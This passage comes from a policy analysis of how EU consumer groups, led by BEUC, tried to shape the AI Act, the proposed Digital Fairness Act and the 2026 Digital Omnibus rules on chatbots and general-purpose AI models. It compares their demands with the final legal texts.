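The proposal would also change the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people whose judgement is impaired by a "specific misfortune or circumstance". This could help an authority argue that a companion app had exploited someone's grief or loneliness.

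The most specific AI rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act are for agents that make contracts on a consumer's behalf. When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose its level of autonomy: they could approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (based on price, for example), or let the agent act alone (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). These rules would apply when a chatbot shops for someone, but not when it gives a wrong answer about an illness. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from the risks of AI agents.

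The Commission's review also found no general right to speak to a human instead of a company's chatbot, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The wider package may address this gap, since the headline of Bergt's *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (2026) refers to "more human service".

For a group like BEUC, the changes to enforcement could matter more than any of these rules. The Commission itself would be able to investigate widespread infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. According to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a parallel reform of the CPC network would also give a greater role to organisations that submit alerts. BEUC supports the package, but its statement focuses on manipulative design, subscriptions and influencers and does not mention chatbots.

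*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. The same criticism applies to the Italian notices, which leave users to find the errors. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, so consumers cannot rely on it before the end of 2027.

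## The call and the AI Act's rules on generative AI

The AI Act is much further along than the Digital Fairness Act, and most of its rules on generative AI now apply. EU lawmakers had drafted several of the most important ones before BEUC published its first statement on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. BEUC lobbied on the Act throughout the negotiations and got some of what it wanted. The call itself could plausibly have influenced the law, but this is undocumented.

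### Drafts from before the call

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict requirements for a list of "high-risk" uses such as biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot did not fit the list. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, noted that the proposal mentioned chatbots only to give them "minimum transparency obligations", which meant telling people they were dealing with a machine. The proposal also banned systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques. The transparency provision grew into Article 50 of the final Act, and the ban grew into Article 5.

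The Council then added general-purpose AI, first proposing certain duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. Under the Czech presidency in late 2022, it proposed that such systems meet all the high-risk requirements, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so governments had started on these rules before the chatbot was public.

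In *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, Mozilla objected that under the Council's position, a developer could escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer ruling out high-risk use. BEUC was also unhappy with the position and later said that governments had ignored crucial issues.

On 14 March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, presented a much stricter draft. As Meyer described it, companies like OpenAI would have to submit their systems to external audits of performance, predictability and safety. They would also have to document the risks they could not reduce, and find and correct biases in their training data. The draft came 16 days before BEUC's first statement and already addressed several of BEUC's concerns.

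### From the call to Parliament's vote

BEUC's statement asked authorities to investigate and proposed no amendments to the AI Act, but it came while Parliament was still working on its text. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that the law would clearly include powerful models like the one behind ChatGPT, but that it was unclear how. In mid-April, a group of prominent AI researchers urged the EU to cover such tools explicitly, according to motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023).

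At least one important duty seems to date from these weeks. Reuters' *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (2023) reported on 28 April that companies would have to disclose copyrighted material used to develop their systems. Meyer's account of the March draft does not mention this duty. BEUC's call is an unlikely source for it, because the call was about deception, manipulation and safety.

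Two parliamentary committees approved the text on 11 May. According to BEUC's *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023), developers of generative AI would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before releasing a system. Ursula Pachl welcomed Parliament's resolve to regulate large language models but said it "remains to be seen" whether this would protect consumers properly. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) gives the vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

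Parliament's new Article 28b set duties for "foundation models" regardless of their risk category. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes these as models trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to many tasks. The term was new to the Act, but Tudorache and Benifei had defined general-purpose AI in almost the same words on 14 March.

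The consumer groups began their campaign aimed at national authorities on 20 June, six days after the vote, so it could have influenced only the negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

### The negotiations of autumn 2023

BEUC wanted Parliament's version to prevail. In July it published detailed recommendations, which Mangin summarised in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*. BEUC said businesses deploying generative AI should monitor its effects on consumers throughout its life and publish their risk assessments, including a short version for lay readers. If they found a risk they could not reduce, the system should stay off the market.

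BEUC's letter of 2 October, *AI Act* (2023), opposed limiting these rules to high-risk uses. In it, Pachl and her colleague Maryant Fernandez warned that ChatGPT and companion apps like Replika would then "hardly be regulated". They also opposed rules for big companies only, arguing that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently and that a small developer could soon become a large company.

By then, Spain was negotiating for the governments and looking for a compromise. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported that Spain would apply the stricter rules only to "high-impact" models and basic transparency duties to the rest. On 23 October, the day before the next round of talks, BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) called the approach unclear and complex, and warned that only systems developed by very large companies might be adequately regulated.

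BEUC described the coming talks as potentially decisive, but for foundation models they were only a preliminary step. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to national representatives, listed the subject for political guidance and left the drafting for later. BEUC therefore raised its objection while the text could still change.

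Negotiators kept the tiers anyway. The Council of the EU (2023) later described the compromise as a merger of both positions, with "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, supplemented by codes of practice. The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December. The next day, BEUC complained in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) that the models behind systems like ChatGPT would not have to undergo an independent audit and faced too few transparency requirements. It said authorities would have to use product safety law, the GDPR and consumer law as an additional safety net, much as it had asked them to do that spring.

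### Did the call influence the text?

BEUC's call came too late to be the origin of the chatbot disclosure rule, the first ban on manipulation or the decision to cover general-purpose AI. The call may have strengthened Parliament's resolve between April and June, when BEUC was one of several groups demanding action on ChatGPT. Gianantonio Da Re cited the consumer groups' warnings in a written question to the Commission, but he asked it in July, after Parliament had adopted its position, and it was not a proposal to amend the Act.

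Later changes to the text are also evidence against a strong influence. The negotiators' draft of 14 March, written before BEUC's call, included external audits, and Parliament's June version, shortly after it, required every foundation-model developer to reduce risks. Neither requirement survived in that form, and the final Act is weaker on both points.

BEUC did better on consumers' rights. The Act lets people complain to an authority and allows consumer groups to bring collective actions, both of which BEUC had requested in its wider campaign on the AI Act, independently of the ChatGPT call. BEUC also wanted a right to take an authority to court for failing to meet its obligations. Parliament supported this, but it is not in the final Act. Such a right might have been useful to BEUC, which had received little response from the consumer-protection and product-safety networks.

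### What the final Act requires

The table compares BEUC's demands with the final rules, including the changes made in 2026.

| Part of the Act | What BEUC wanted in 2023 | Final text | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5: banned practices | Protection from manipulation and a ban on emotion recognition aimed at consumers | A ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm; the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
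| Article 50: transparency | Transparency as one duty among several | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI and must mark generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 53: all general-purpose AI models | Specific rules for all generative AI, including published risk assessments | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025; for older models, 2 August 2027 |
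| Articles 51 and 55: models with systemic risk | Risk reduction for every generative AI system and independent audits of the underlying models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for this group only, with no compulsory independent audit | 2 August 2025; for older models, 2 August 2027 |

Article 5 is broader than the 2021 proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques. An authority must show that a technique seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The decision does not have to be transactional, as it does under the UCPD. The article could therefore apply to a free companion app that pressures a lonely user into cutting off friends. But the authority must also show that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely, so the UCPD is still easier to use against ordinary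 sales pressure.

The disclosure rule in Article 50 will change little for ChatGPT's users, who generally know that they are talking to software, and it does not apply where this is obvious. It also does not require a warning that answers may be false, which the Italian authority obtained from DeepSeek and others under consumer law. Marking AI-generated content is more useful against fraud and disinformation, if the marks survive copying and editing and other services check for them.

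Most of the information required under Article 53 goes to authorities and to companies that build products on a model. Consumers get the summary of training content, which may help them find out what kinds of sources a developer used but does not include how often the chatbot is wrong about medicine.

### Does the Act regulate only the largest companies?

BEUC's October objection was partly right. Article 53 applies to developers of any size, with some exemptions for open-source models, and Articles 5 and 50 also have no size threshold. But the duty to assess and reduce a model's risks, which matters most for the harms on BEUC's list, applies only to models with systemic risk. For other models, BEUC's prediction of "only weak transparency requirements" was fairly accurate, unless someone uses the model in a high-risk system.

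A model's tier depends on the computing power used to train it, not on the size of the company. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10^25 and put it above.

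A small company with enough funding could cross that threshold, and a large one can release models that stay below it. But the largest models are so expensive to train that most developers in the upper tier are big or very well funded. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose one.

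There is a good case for tiering developers' duties. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argued, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, that applying every duty in full to every developer was unnecessary and might impede innovation. It would also strengthen companies already far ahead, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they could most easily afford to comply. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, likewise presented the deal on the AI Act as a balance between user safety and innovation by start-ups (Breton, 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*).

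BEUC had already countered that consumers do not care whether the company that harms them is small or large. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different risks. Extensive testing for dangerous capabilities is expensive and makes most sense for the most powerful models. Whether a companion app exploits a lonely teenager depends much more on its design, audience and how it makes money. Training compute is a poor measure of that risk, and a small app built on someone else's model can pose it. The Act leaves such cases mainly to its Article 5 and to the consumer and data-protection laws that BEUC cited in 2023.

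BEUC also criticised the December deal for relying on companies' goodwill. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI illustrates the problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office met the code's signatories in July 2026 and discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a developer consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors were already doing so. The AI Office said companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. These conditions are stricter than pure self-regulation, but a competitor's conduct can still affect how much risk a signatory accepts.

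### How long consumers had to wait

In April 2023, BEUC expected the Act to take another three or four years to apply. The ban on manipulation applied sooner than that, in less than two years, as did the duties on new general-purpose models, which followed in August 2025. Article 50 took three years and four months, which was within BEUC's estimate.

Developers have longer, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. These include GPT-4, one of the models that prompted the call. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. BEUC's practical point was therefore more accurate than its forecast, because the Act imposed no duties specific to the models behind chatbots for more than two years after the call.

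### The 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI

In late 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. It said it wanted to boost Europe's competitiveness and make compliance easier while keeping the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights (IDPC, 2026, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*), and the changes entered into force on 27 July.

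The final regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, gives more specific reasons. The technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities that would supervise those systems were both late. Lawmakers therefore moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change does not affect most everyday chatbot conversations, but the rules delayed to December 2027 also cover emotion recognition, which BEUC had asked lawmakers in October 2023 to classify as at least high-risk.

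The delay for generative AI was much shorter. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months to start marking their output, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". BEUC had asked for a November deadline in its *AI Omnibus* paper of April 2026, but the deadline was set for 2 December. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI took effect in August as planned, as Fadilpašić (2026) reminded businesses in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. By late August, according to Uuk, Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by its chatbot Claude.

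Lawmakers also added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) called the ban a "long overdue" response to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot that generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children on the social network X. In April, however, BEUC had asked for a careful assessment of how the ban would affect open-source models.

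The omnibus did not change the main duties in Articles 53 and 55, and most of BEUC's criticism concerned other parts. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), published on the day of the deal, BEUC objected to the delays, the exemption for machinery, lighter rules for some larger companies and the Commission's new power to limit certain high-risk requirements later. It welcomed the shorter deadline for marking.

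BEUC also warned of "uncontrolled processing" of sensitive personal data. The new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system or model to use such data to detect and correct bias, which previously only providers of high-risk systems could do. "Uncontrolled" is too strong, because providers may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data would be inadequate, and they must delete it afterwards. Two of BEUC's concerns from 2023, privacy and bias, conflict here, since it can be hard to measure discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group.

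Critics on the other side thought the omnibus did too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates AI and that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy time. That description of the changes is reasonable for the high-risk rules, most of which the omnibus postponed without removing, but it does not fit the new bans or the changes to supervision.

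The AI Office alone now enforces the Act against providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also supervises AI systems that count as very large search engines under the DSA, so it is responsible for ChatGPT on both grounds. It can inspect companies, fine them or accept binding commitments. National authorities generally still supervise apps built on another company's model.

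In April, BEUC asked for national authorities to be able to open cases when the Commission did not act. Under the final text, they can only ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will and, if not, why. Consumers can also complain, but that deadline does not apply to their complaints.
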